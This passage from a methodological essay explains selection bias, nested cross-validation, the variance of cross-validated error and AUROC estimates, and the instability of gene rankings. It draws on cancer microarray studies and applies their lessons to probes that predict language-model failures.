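Using all 5,422 genes involves no selection, and the internal and external error estimates agree. Using only 64 genes makes the internal error much lower but the external error only slightly lower. Predicting no metastasis for everyone would be wrong for 44% of these patients.

Van 't Veer and colleagues reported a signature of 70 genes. McLachlan and colleagues point out that anyone who has only those 70 measurements cannot correct the selection bias, because full cross-validation has to repeat the selection from the longer list of genes. If an evaluator published only the selected activations, other researchers would have the same problem.

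The effect is just as large in recent data. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports an attempt to recognise Parkinson's disease from gene expression in blood. The AUROC was 0.998 when the 50 best measurements were chosen on the full cohort and 0.711 when they were chosen inside each fold. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.10 to 0.48, so its size is uncertain.

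The same experiment also shows that using labels to choose features can help. An elastic net, a classifier that combines the ridge and lasso penalties, performed no better than guessing when given the 1,000 measurements that varied most between patients. Its AUROC rose to between 0.71 and 0.80 when it was given measurements chosen inside the folds for their relation to the disease.

Choosing the most variable measurements on the full cohort did not inflate the performance estimate, because this step does not use the labels. But *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) cites work by Moscovich and Rosset in which variance filtering and rescaling biased cross-validation estimates, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. Fitting these steps only on the training cases in each fold avoids this bias.

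Mistakes of this kind were common. Dupuy and Simon (2007), in *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome and Guidelines*, examined 42 studies published in 2004 and found at least one of three basic flaws in 21 of them. The first was poor control of false positives when listing genes related to outcome. The second was clustering patients on genes chosen for their link to the outcome, then presenting the match between clusters and outcome as a discovery. The third was incorrect cross-validation.

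The third flaw, using the held-out patients' outcomes before testing, occurred in 12 of the 13 studies that relied on cross-validation but in none of the 15 that used a separate test set. Keeping the test cases separate seems to have prevented this mistake, which is easy to make when the same cases serve for both training and testing.

### Tuning leaks labels too

An analyst who selects features correctly inside each fold can still leak labels when tuning settings. Most methods have settings, such as the ridge penalty λ. Analysts often cross-validate several values, keep the one with the lowest error and report that error. They have then used the same held-out labels both to choose the value and to measure its error.

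Varma and Simon measured the effect on at least 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 40 samples and 6,000 features that carried no signal. They tuned the shrinkage Δ of the shrunken centroids method and two settings of a support vector machine. For the support vector machine, they chose three features again each time they held out a sample, so the held-out labels could influence the classifier only through tuning.

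| Method | Mean estimated error at the best setting | True error | Data sets with an estimate below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50% | 18.5% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50% | 38% in the abstract, 22.2% in the results |

The paper does not explain the discrepancy in the last cell. Whichever figure is right, a researcher whose data were pure noise would often have obtained a result that looked publishable.

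Varma and Simon give a simple argument for why this happens. Suppose K settings all have the same true error E, and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below E. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest one falls below E is

1 − (1/2)ᴷ,

which is 99.9% for ten settings. The size of the bias depends on how noisy the estimates are. If each has standard deviation s, the lowest of ten will be about 1.54s below E on average, and the lowest of 100 about 2.5s below. For 40 cases and a true error of 50%, s is at least √(0.25/40), or 7.9 percentage points. The best of ten independent estimates would then average about 38%, close to the shrunken centroids result. With 300 prompts, s is 2.9 points and the best of ten would average about 46%. Neighbouring values of a setting usually give similar estimates, so trying 100 values of λ may produce no more bias than trying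 a few independent ones.

The choice of method is another setting, and it can do more damage. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, imitated an analyst who tries many variants and reports the best result. They took the colon data and 102 prostate samples and shuffled the labels so that no real relationship remained. They then ran 124 variants on each dataset, combining ten standard methods with different numbers of genes, ways of ranking genes and settings. They correctly selected genes inside each fold.

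In each of 20 shuffles of the class labels, Boulesteix and Strobl recorded the lowest error among all the variants. The median of these errors was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data, while always guessing the larger class would give 35% and 49%. When they fixed the number of genes and the way of ranking them, the medians rose to 34% and 46%, still below the rates from guessing. Choosing among the ten methods therefore caused some of the bias.

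They also ran the 124 variants on the real labels, using between 60% and 95% of the samples. For the colon data, the lowest error rate stayed at about 12 to 13% at every sample size. Each variant did worse with fewer samples, but the error estimates also became noisier, which pushed the lowest one further below the average and roughly cancelled out the loss. A learning curve that plots only the best result at each sample size can therefore look flat even when more cases would help.

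### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat the search for the best setting as part of training, and to repeat the whole search inside each fold. This takes two loops of cross-validation, one inside the other. For the running example, with 32 layers to choose from and five values of λ, the procedure is:

1. Split the 300 prompts into ten outer folds and set one aside.
2. Split the remaining 270 prompts into five inner folds.
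3. Cross-validate each of the 160 combinations of layer and λ on the inner folds, repeating any feature selection each time.
4. Take the combination with the best inner score and retrain it on all 270 prompts.
5. Use the resulting rule to predict the 30 prompts set aside in step 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other nine outer folds, and average the errors on the outer folds.
7. To build the predictor for future use, run steps 2 to 4 once more on all 300 prompts.

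The inner scores are still optimistic, so the evaluator should report only the outer average. The evaluator may select different layers in different outer folds, which is fine because the outer average estimates the performance of the whole search procedure.

*RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of fits in the inner search as the number of outer folds times the number of inner folds times the number of settings. Here that is 10 × 5 × 160, or 8,000 fits. This takes little compute for linear probes trained on about 200 prompts, but a lot for methods that fine-tune a language model each time.

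Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation removed the optimism. On data without signal, the nested estimate of the error for tuned shrunken centroids was 54.2%, and the true error was 50.0%. When ten of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes, the nested estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, and the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute these slight overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That may explain the second result but not the first, because a larger training sample can't reduce the error when the data contain no signal. A likelier cause of the first is that removing a case shifts the training data away from it, which may also have produced 11 errors instead of 10 in the earlier simulation.

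In the breast cancer data, nested cross-validation removed the apparent benefit of selecting genes. McLachlan and colleagues had found an external error of 29% with eight genes, the joint lowest of the 14 numbers of genes they tried. When they repeated the choice of number inside each fold, the estimate rose to 37%, the same as for using all 5,422 genes. In a later set of 240 patients with known outcomes, the same correction raised the error only from 26% to 28%. With three times as many patients, the estimates were presumably less noisy, so choosing the lowest one understated the error by less.

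*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) says that preprocessing choices, feature selection, settings, probability thresholds and even the type of model belong in the inner loop of nested cross-validation. It also notes that this method cannot correct wrong labels or an unrepresentative sample, and that it cannot help if related cases end up on both sides of an outer split.

Nested cross-validation also does not account for decisions that people make outside the code. If the evaluator sees a disappointing outer average, changes the list of layers and runs everything again, the outer labels have influenced the choice of layers. Boulesteix and Strobl therefore advise keeping some cases untouched until the end if the sample is large enough, which they put at roughly 150 cases or more. An evaluator with 300 prompts could do this but would have fewer prompts left for training.

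### Where a forecast of model failures can leak

The same leaks can occur when the cases are prompts, because the arithmetic does not depend on what the columns of the table measure. The following list is an inference from how researchers build failure predictors, not a record of known errors.

| Choice | How held-out labels can influence it |
|---|---|
| Layer | The evaluator trains a probe on every layer and reports the layer with the highest test score |
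| Activations within a layer | The evaluator ranks activations on all the labels before splitting the prompts |
| Embedding | The evaluator tries several embedding models and reports the one that predicts failure best |
| Prompt category | The evaluator groups prompts by features already chosen for their link to failure |
| Judge threshold | The evaluator moves the score at which an answer counts as a failure until failures become easier to predict |
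| Probe | The evaluator compares several kinds of probe and reports the winner's score as its expected performance |

Prompt categories can mislead in the same way as the patient clusters that Dupuy and Simon criticised. Dupuy and Simon simulated 50 patients with 10,000 random genes and a random outcome, clustered the patients on the genes that happened to correlate with the outcome, and got two clusters that convincingly matched it. In the running example, about 200 of the 4,096 activations would pass a 5% significance test even if the labels were coin flips. Clusters built from those 200 would appear to show a type of prompt on which the model fails.

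The judge threshold differs from the other choices because it changes the labels. Nested cross-validation would give a valid error estimate for the chosen threshold, but choosing it this way would define failure as whatever the probe can easily predict. It is better to fix the threshold before training any probe.

Choosing a layer is probably the most common of these steps, and it inflates the AUROC much less than choosing individual features. With 150 failures and 150 passes, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of about 0.033. The best of 32 unrelated layers with useless scores would average about 0.57, compared with 0.87 for the 20 selected activations. Feature selection inflates the result more because it combines 20 features that each match the labels by chance, while a layer scan keeps only one such score. The bias from a layer scan grows when failures are rare. With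 30 failures and 270 passes, the best layer would average about 0.62.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this effect on a language model by separating true statements from false ones in 45 matched pairs. Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs 200 times and scanned all 29 layers each time. With the swapped labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of the repetitions. With the real labels it was 0.938, so layer choice could explain only a small part of the score's margin over chance.

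*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that the best layer of one small Llama model had an AUROC of 0.86, while the average across its layers was 0.56. A real signal in only a few layers would produce this gap, but so could chance if the test set was small. Repeating the comparison of layers with shuffled labels would help distinguish these explanations.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared choosing a layer by its test score with choosing it on separate validation data, though in models of electrical brain recordings, not language models. Choosing by test score raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it reversed the finding on whether the chosen layer did better than the model's final one.

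The choice of which model layer to use can be unreliable when positive cases are scarce, as *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and Yu, 2026) shows. Huang and colleagues wanted to forecast when an instruction to check the image would change a model's yes-or-no answer to a question about it. Their score measured how widely the model spread its attention at one of 32 layers. In a pilot with 100 questions, layer 30 did best, with an AUROC of 0.675, but on 489 questions its AUROC was 0.298, worse than guessing. They chose layer 23, which had an AUROC of 0.796 on the 489 questions but only 0.60 to 0.67 on the full question sets.

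The instruction changed about 6% of the answers on the easiest question set, so a pilot of 100 such questions would contain only about six positive cases. But the reversal at layer 30 may simply have arisen because Huang and colleagues flipped every pilot score below 0.5. All 32 pilot scores are above 0.5, as they would be in that case, and the original score for layer 30 would have been 0.325, close to the later 0.298. Flipping cannot explain the fall at layer 23, but picking the best of 32 layers on about 30 positive cases could account for perhaps half of it.

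Researchers who build probes handle the problem in different ways. *Legible Failures* (2026) identifies layer selection as the step where leakage could occur, so it fits the probe on one third of the trials, chooses the layer on another third and reports results from the last. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by cross-validation within the training data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) includes a check that chooses the layer using folds that keep variants of the same problem together. Such grouping can affect which layer is chosen. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), one layer's held-out accuracy was 0.244 when matched pairs were split across folds and 0.56 when they were kept together.

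Other papers report results from the layer that scores best on the test data, and say so. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares some methods at what it calls the "oracle layer". *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains a probe on every layer and takes the best held-out score. It explains that this score measures the strongest signal available, not how well a procedure for choosing layers would perform, and suggests that users choose the layer on a separate calibration set. Such scores can help show whether a model's activations contain a signal, but an evaluator should expect a somewhat lower score in practice.

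Ranking individual activations carries more risk because it corresponds directly to gene selection. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) ranks neurons by how well each one detects false medical answers and keeps the top k. It also reports that, in one model, 500 neurons picked at random had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.769 for the whole layer. Picking neurons at random cannot introduce feature selection bias, although the choice of layer still can.

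There seems to be no audit of failure predictors comparable to Dupuy and Simon's, and no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a published forecast of language-model failures lost most of its accuracy once someone redid the selection inside the cross-validation folds. One reason may be that many probes use every activation in a layer with a ridge penalty, so they select no features and avoid the most damaging kind of leak.

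The most direct test of tuning bias in this area found almost none. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a language model's answers were correct. For one model, nested cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.905 and ordinary cross-validation gave 0.910. For a second model, the ordinary estimate was lower than the nested one, at 0.761 compared with 0.788. The test was mild because the inner loop chose only the number of dimensions to compress the activations into, from ten options, and the ordinary estimate used a fixed eight dimensions instead of whichever number scored best.

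An evaluator can check for most of these leaks without knowing where they are by shuffling the 300 labels, rerunning every step from feature selection to the final score, and repeating this a few hundred times. A procedure without leaks will average an AUROC of about 0.5. The procedure that picks 20 activations first would average about 0.87 if the activations were independent, which would show that its score on the real labels is not evidence of predictive ability.

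## How far a cross-validated estimate can lie from the true error

Cross-validation that leaks no labels gives roughly the right error estimate on average over many data sets. But an evaluator has only one data set, and the estimate from it can be badly wrong, as in Simon's simulation with random labels.

### Small bias, wide spread

Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating misclassification error*, measured this spread under easy conditions. They simulated a population of 10,000 cases with five features, all informative, so the classifier did not have to select any. They drew 1,000 small samples and trained a classifier on each. They estimated each classifier's error by leave-one-out cross-validation, then measured its true error on the rest of the population.

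| Cases | Difference between the classes | Average true error | Average estimate | Standard deviation of (estimate − true error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Small | 38.3% | 38.8% | 8.3 points |
| 100 | Small | 35.4% | 35.2% | 5.4 points |
| 50 | Large | 9.7% | 10.1% | 4.8 points |
| 100 | Large | 8.0% | 7.9% | 2.8 points |

The average cross-validated estimate is never more than about half a percentage point from the true error. But with 50 cases and a small difference between the classes, a single estimate can easily be off by 8 points, and about one in 20 will be off by more than 16.

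An estimate with less spread can still be biased. Ounpraseuth and colleagues also tried a bootstrap version, which repeats cross-validation on data sets resampled from the original. In the first row of the table, it cut the standard deviation from 8.3 to 4.7 points, but the average estimate fell to 27.1%, about 11 points too low. Resampling duplicates some cases, so a copy of a held-out case can remain in the training data.

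A standard way to combine bias and spread is the root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the true error. Hanczar, Hua and Dougherty (2007), in *Decorrelation of the True and Estimated Classifier Errors in High-Dimensional Settings*, split it up as follows:

RMS² = Var(estimate − true error) + bias²

Var(estimate − true error) = σ²_est + σ²_true − 2ρ σ_est σ_true.

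Here σ_est and σ_true are the standard deviations of the estimate and of the true error from one sample to the next, and ρ is the correlation between them. The true error varies because each sample produces a different predictor. The correlation matters a lot with a few dozen cases but hardly at all with thousands, because both standard deviations are then close to zero. If σ_est is 8 points and σ_true is 4, the standard deviation of the difference between the estimate and the true error is 4 points when ρ is 1 and √(64 + 16), or 8.9 points, when ρ is 0. When ρ is 0, the estimate also does not indicate whether this predictor is better or worse than others built in the same way.

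### Fifty patients at a time

Dougherty and Dalton (2013), in *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification*, reproduce an experiment that compares cross-validated error with true error on real tumours. The data came from 295 breast cancer patients, 115 with a good prognosis and 180 with a poor one, and covered the 2,000 genes whose expression varied most. The experimenters drew 50 patients at random and chose ten genes with a t-test, which compares the difference between class averages with the variation inside the classes. They then trained a linear classifier and estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation. Finally, they tested the classifier on the other 245 patients and took the result as its true error. They repeated this procedure 10,000 times.

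The estimates scattered widely, and the line that best predicted true error from estimated error was almost flat, so a low estimate did not indicate a noticeably better classifier than a high one. Dougherty and Dalton add that such lines sometimes slope downward, so that a lower estimate predicts a higher true error, and that in some simple models the correlation is provably negative.

The design probably understates the correlation somewhat. A test on 245 patients has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and this noise weakens any measured correlation. Also, when the 50 patients drawn include more than their share of hard cases, the 245 left for the test are easier. Hanczar and colleagues avoided both problems in their simulated data by testing each classifier on 10,000 generated cases. They still report that the correlation was typically very small when the classifier's features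 had to be selected from the data.

Feature selection makes the difference between estimated and true error more variable, even when the analyst repeats the selection correctly in every fold. Xiao, Hua and Dougherty (2007), in *Quantification of the Impact of Feature Selection on the Variance of Cross-Validation*, compared classifiers that had to find their features with classifiers given the best features in advance. In many of their cases, selection accounted for more than half of the variance of that difference. Hanczar and colleagues attribute the added variance mainly to a loss of correlation between estimated and true error, not to noisier estimates.

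Skipping feature selection does not solve the problem. When Hanczar and colleagues used every feature, the correlation between estimated and true error was again lower than with a small set known in advance, and it was not consistently higher or lower than with feature selection. If this carries over to activations, a probe that uses all 4,096 has no clear advantage in this respect over one that selects 20.

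### The average performance of a procedure

Cross-validation tests a procedure for building rules rather than the finished rule, which helps explain the weak correlation. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that it estimates the finished rule's error less well than it estimates the average error of all the rules that the same procedure would produce from other training sets of the same size.

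The proof covers ordinary least squares, which fits a weighted sum of features without a penalty and needs more cases than features. It assumes that the true relationship is linear, with normally distributed noise of constant size. The true error of the fitted rule then depends only on its weights, while the cross-validated estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed and fitted values. For any fixed set of feature values, the weights and residuals are statistically independent, so the estimate and the true error are too.

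If a colleague had cases with exactly the same feature values but fresh noise in the outcomes, the colleague's cross-validated estimate would therefore be as good a guide to the true error of the evaluator's rule as the evaluator's own estimate.

A probe with a ridge penalty, more features than cases and pass-or-fail labels violates most of these assumptions. In simulations, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the cross-validated estimate and the finished rule's true error for logistic regression, and a weak one for penalised regression. A probe's cross-validated estimate is therefore likely to be weakly correlated with its true error.

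An evaluator who wants the error of one particular rule can combine two sources of information. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, train a rule on one part of the data and test it on the rest, then pull the result towards the average over many other random splits. In the simpler of their two versions,

estimate = (e₀/s² + ē/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²),

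where e₀ is the error on the rule's own test cases, s is its standard error, ē is the average over the splits, and τ is the standard deviation of true error between rules. If e₀ is 30% with a standard error of 5 points, ē is 24% and τ is 3 points, the estimate is 25.6%.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on 300 bicycle hire records, training on 80 and testing on 220. The method reduced the average mistake in the estimated error by only about 5 or 6% compared with using either source alone.

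### Error bars that are too short

The usual error bar for a cross-validated estimate treats the n held-out errors as independent. They are not independent, because the training sets overlap and every case helps to train the rules that predict the cases in other folds. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, show that with m cases per fold the variance has three parts:

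Var = (1/n) σ² + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ.

Here σ² is the variance of the error on a single case, ω is the covariance between errors on two cases in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between errors on two cases in different folds. The usual error bar includes only the first term. For 300 prompts in ten folds, the three multipliers are 1/300, 29/300 and 270/300, so even a tiny γ can add a lot to the variance. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.005, the variance is about 2.5 times the usual figure (1 + 299 × 0.005). At an error rate of 25%, the standard error rises from 2.5 to about 4.0 points.

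Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can estimate the two covariances from the held-out errors, and so correct the error bar, without bias for every possible population. They first showed that only formulas built from products of pairs of errors could work. If μ is the average error, the expected product is σ² + μ² for a case paired with itself, ω + μ² for two cases in the same fold, and γ + μ² for two cases in different folds. To reproduce the variance, the formula must give these products total weights of 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But the weights must add up to 0 to cancel the unknown μ², so no set of weights can meet both requirements.

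Reshuffling the same cases into new folds does not help, because it does not produce an independent data set. The missing terms can also be large. When Bengio and Grandvalet simulated data with some extreme outliers, γ contributed about as much to the variance as σ² did, even with 20 times as many cases as features.

The theorem does not rule out good approximations, and Bates and colleagues propose one. They first test the usual intervals on data with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. With 200 cases, the intervals still missed 21% of the time.

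Their remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but it measures uncertainty instead of choosing settings:

1. Hold out one fold and cross-validate on the remaining cases to get an error estimate.
2. Train a rule on all the remaining cases and measure its error on the held-out fold.
3. Square the gap between the two figures, and subtract the part that comes from the small size of the held-out fold.
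4. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions into folds (they used 200), and average the results.

The average estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation, and its square root sets the width of the interval. In the same simulations, the new intervals did not contain the true error 13% of the time with 90 cases and 8% with 200. The method takes thousands of fits, which is practical for a linear probe.

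### Worthless or provisional?

From evidence like the 295-patient experiment, Dougherty and Dalton conclude that such error estimates are worthless. They call any paper "scientifically vacuous" if it reports one without showing how accurate the estimator is on data of that kind. An analyst who assumes nothing about the population can rely only on guarantees that hold for every population, and these are very weak. For example, when leave-one-out cross-validation is applied to a simple rule that sorts cases into bins and takes a majority vote in each, the guarantee with 200 cases is that the RMS error of the estimate is at most 0.506. That bound is looser than the 0.5 an analyst could guarantee by ignoring the data and always estimating the error rate as 50%. Dougherty and Dalton conclude that small samples can support knowledge only when prior knowledge narrows the range of possible populations.

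Simon and colleagues regard full cross-validation as a sound provisional estimate. Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer (2005), in *Prediction error estimation*, compared several methods on simulated, gene-expression and protein data, repeating feature selection each time. Leave-one-out, five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation were among the methods with the lowest mean squared error. In small studies, resubstitution and a single split into training and test cases were seriously biased. Molinaro and colleagues also criticised an earlier comparison by Ulisses Braga-Neto and Dougherty for leaving feature selection out of the resampling. That criticism does not apply to the 2007 studies by Dougherty's group, which repeated feature selection within the resampling. However, cross-validation can still be too inaccurate even when it is the best method available.

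The two sides partly answer different questions. Ounpraseuth and colleagues consider cross-validation sound for judging how well a type of classifier generalises, but problematic for estimating the error of one trained classifier. The 295-patient experiment addresses only the second use. It fixes the population and tests whether the estimate can distinguish samples that produce a more accurate classifier from those that produce a less accurate one. A researcher with new data usually does not know how hard the prediction problem is, and cross-validation can help estimate this even if ρ is zero. In the simulations with 50 cases, the average true error was about 10% for one population and 38% for the other. An estimate of 12% would very rarely come from the second.

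Calling cross-validation "worthless" in general therefore goes too far, but the spread is still a serious limit. With 50 cases, cross-validation can distinguish an easy problem from a hard one, but not a true error of 30% from one of 38%. If the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the 5.4 points for 100 cases would become about 3 points for 300. That is precise enough to show that a failure predictor works, but often not which of two similar predictors is better. These figures extrapolate from results with five well-chosen features, and the spread may be worse with 4,096 activations. An evaluator with several thousand easily labelled prompts could check by repeating the breast cancer experiment, drawing 300 prompts at a time and testing each predictor on the rest.

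### What a separate test set guarantees

Holding out a test set gives a guarantee that cross-validation lacks. If the finished predictor has true error e, its error rate on m independent test cases has variance e(1 − e)/m. This is largest when e is one half, so for any predictor and any population,

RMS ≤ 1 / (2√m).

With 100 test prompts, the standard error of the estimated error rate is at most 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends at most about 10 points either way. If the true error is only 10%, the standard error is 3 points. Halving the maximum standard error takes four times as many prompts.

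The evaluator in the running example could train on 200 prompts and test on the other 100. The guarantee would then apply to the rule trained on 200, but not to a rule trained afterwards on all 300. Writing another 100 prompts for the test would let the evaluator use all 300 for training.

For a small test set, the usual interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is a poor choice. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. Intervals from the bootstrap also fell short. The paper recommends either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

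(p + z²/2m ± z √(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m),

where p is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Result on the test set | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 0 errors in 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% |

The usual interval fails worst in the second row, where a perfect score on 30 prompts gives it zero width, even though that score is compatible with a true error rate of 11%. The Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, runs from 0.1% to 11.2%.

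These intervals assume independent questions. They do not correct for the correlations between held-out errors in cross-validation, so they are better suited to a separate test set.

### The number of failures limits the precision of an AUROC

An error rate is a poor measure when failures are rare. If a model fails on 15 of 300 prompts, a rule that always predicts a pass is wrong only 5% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem, but the precision of an AUROC estimate depends mostly on the number of failures.

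James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of A measured on f failures and g passes,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (f − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (g − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (f × g),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random failures both outrank a random pass, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random failure outranks two random passes.

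Suppose the AUROC is 0.75, with 15 failures and 285 passes. Then Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.19, 0.53 and 22.82. Dividing their sum by 15 × 285 gives a variance of 0.0055, so the standard error is 0.074. The 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.90, so the predictor could be anywhere from slightly better than guessing to very good.

The last term dominates. It grows in proportion to the number of passes, but so does the number by which the formula divides it, and the two cancel. With many passes,

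SE² ≈ (Q₂ − A²) / f,

which contains the number of failures but not the number of prompts. The table applies the full formula to the same AUROC of 0.75.

| Prompts | Failures | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 0.074 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 0.073 | 0.61 to 0.89 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.053 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.063 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| 300 | 150 | 0.028 | 0.69 to 0.81 |

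Precision depends mainly on the number of cases in the scarcer class, whether failures or passes. When failures are scarce, adding 2,700 passes barely changes the interval, and 60 prompts with 30 failures give a more precise result than 3,000 prompts with 15. To narrow the interval to 0.05 either side of 0.75, an evaluator needs about 125 failures, or about 2,500 prompts if the model fails on 5% of them.

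The formula treats the predictor as fixed and the test cases as independent. For cross-validated scores, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) found in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* that cross-validation can also bias an AUROC downwards. Many analysts pool the risk scores from all the folds and compute one AUROC. With ten folds, this method sometimes gave values below 0.3 on random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5. This happens because a fold with more failures than average leaves fewer in its training set, so the rule trained on that set gives lower risk scores.

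In an extreme case, a predictor ignores the prompt and uses the failure rate in its training data as the risk score. With 15 failures in 300 prompts and one prompt held out at a time, every failure gets a score of 14/299 and every pass gets 15/299. Every failure therefore ranks below every pass, and the pooled AUROC is 0.

Parker and colleagues recommend computing an AUROC within each fold and averaging the results, or keeping the class proportions the same in every fold. Fifteen failures cannot be divided equally among ten folds, but they can be divided among five, with three failures and 57 passes in each.

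### How many prompts to collect

Medical statisticians have formulas for the number of cases needed to train a predictor. Richard Riley and colleagues give one for regression models of clinical outcomes:

n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)).

Here p is the number of features the analyst considers, including any dropped later. R² is the Cox–Snell measure of how much of the variation in outcomes the model is expected to explain. S is the factor by which the analyst would have to multiply the fitted effects to correct for overfitting, and the usual target is 0.9. If nothing better is known, Riley and colleagues suggest setting R² to 15% of its maximum, which depends on how common the outcome is.

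When half the prompts fail, the maximum is 0.75, so R² is about 0.11 and 300 prompts are enough for four features. When 5% fail, the maximum is 0.33, so R² is about 0.05 and 300 prompts are enough for only one or two. For 4,096 activations, the formula gives a minimum of about 300,000 prompts in the first case and 700,000 in the second.

Probes have worked with far fewer labels than that, as in Wu and Wei's study. The formula is for regression without a penalty, so it is a sensible guide for a short list of features, such as prompt length, topic and another model's result. It is a poor guide for a probe with a ridge penalty, for which a learning curve is more useful.

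For the test set, an evaluator can plan from earlier results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied benchmarks in which several problems share a source, such as one template with different numbers filled in. With V problems per source, the standard deviation of the score grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (V − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. The evaluator estimates r from a pilot or from other models' published results. For a small mathematics model, r was 0.74. Its score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten. The simple formula underestimated this growth by 13 to 21%, because it ignores the fact that the templates came from a limited pool. A version that allowed for this was almost exact.

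If the 300 prompts in the running example were five variants of each of 60 templates, and r were again 0.74, they would measure the model's failure rate about as precisely as 76 unrelated prompts. A failure predictor's errors may have a different r, which the evaluator would have to estimate separately.

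## Why rankings of genes and of risky capabilities change from sample to sample

Researchers with few cases may learn roughly how well a predictor works and still not know which features matter most. By 2003, three groups had published lists of genes linked to survival in breast cancer that hardly overlapped. One group listed 456 genes and another 231, but only 17 were on both lists. The third listed 128, and just two of them were among the 456. An evaluator who ranks a model's capabilities by how often they lead to unsafe behaviour can expect similarly unstable rankings, because many items have similar true values and noise in each measurement can change which ones rank highest.

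### Many lists from one data set

The three groups had studied different patients with different chips and methods, which might have explained the disagreement. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed those differences by applying one method to one data set. They used van 't Veer and colleagues' data on 96 breast cancer patients, keeping the 5,852 genes that passed a filter for variation in expression. They ranked the genes by correlation with outcome in 77 patients and built one classifier from the top 70, another from the genes ranked 71 to 140, and so on down the list. They then tested each classifier on the other 19 patients.

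Seven of the lower-ranked gene sets, including the one ranked 701 to 770, predicted outcome as well as the top 70 genes. Ein-Dor and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 random splits of the patients. In more than 70% of the splits, at least one lower-ranked set matched the top 70, and on average about four did.

Some of these matches could be luck, since a single patient in a test set of 19 changes the error by five percentage points. The changes in the gene list are stronger evidence. Ein-Dor and colleagues repeatedly drew 77 of the 96 patients and listed the top 70 genes each time. Any two draws shared at least 58 patients, yet two lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. Drawing the patients with replacement, which better imitates separate studies, cut the overlap to 12.2 genes.

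The ranking changed from sample to sample because many genes had similar correlations with outcome, and 77 patients were too few to measure those correlations precisely. About 1,234 genes were related to outcome, allowing for 10% false positives. A gene's correlation varied by about 0.1 between samples of that size, while the correlations of the top genes were only 0.3 to 0.5. Even a gene ranked around 1,000th had some chance of reaching the top 70 in another sample.

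In *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005) found the same instability when they reanalysed the seven largest studies that had tried to predict cancer outcomes from microarrays. They replaced each study's single split into training and validation patients with many random splits. The lists of genes depended strongly on which patients were in the training set. In five of the seven studies, the predictors did no better than chance.

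In a later review, *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer*, Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2007) described drawing 78 of the 97 patients in the van 't Veer data 500 times and listing the 50 genes most correlated with outcome each time. In all, 564 different genes made at least one list. Only 14 of the 70 genes that van 't Veer and colleagues had published appeared in more than half of the lists, along with ten genes they had not published.

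### How many patients a stable list needs

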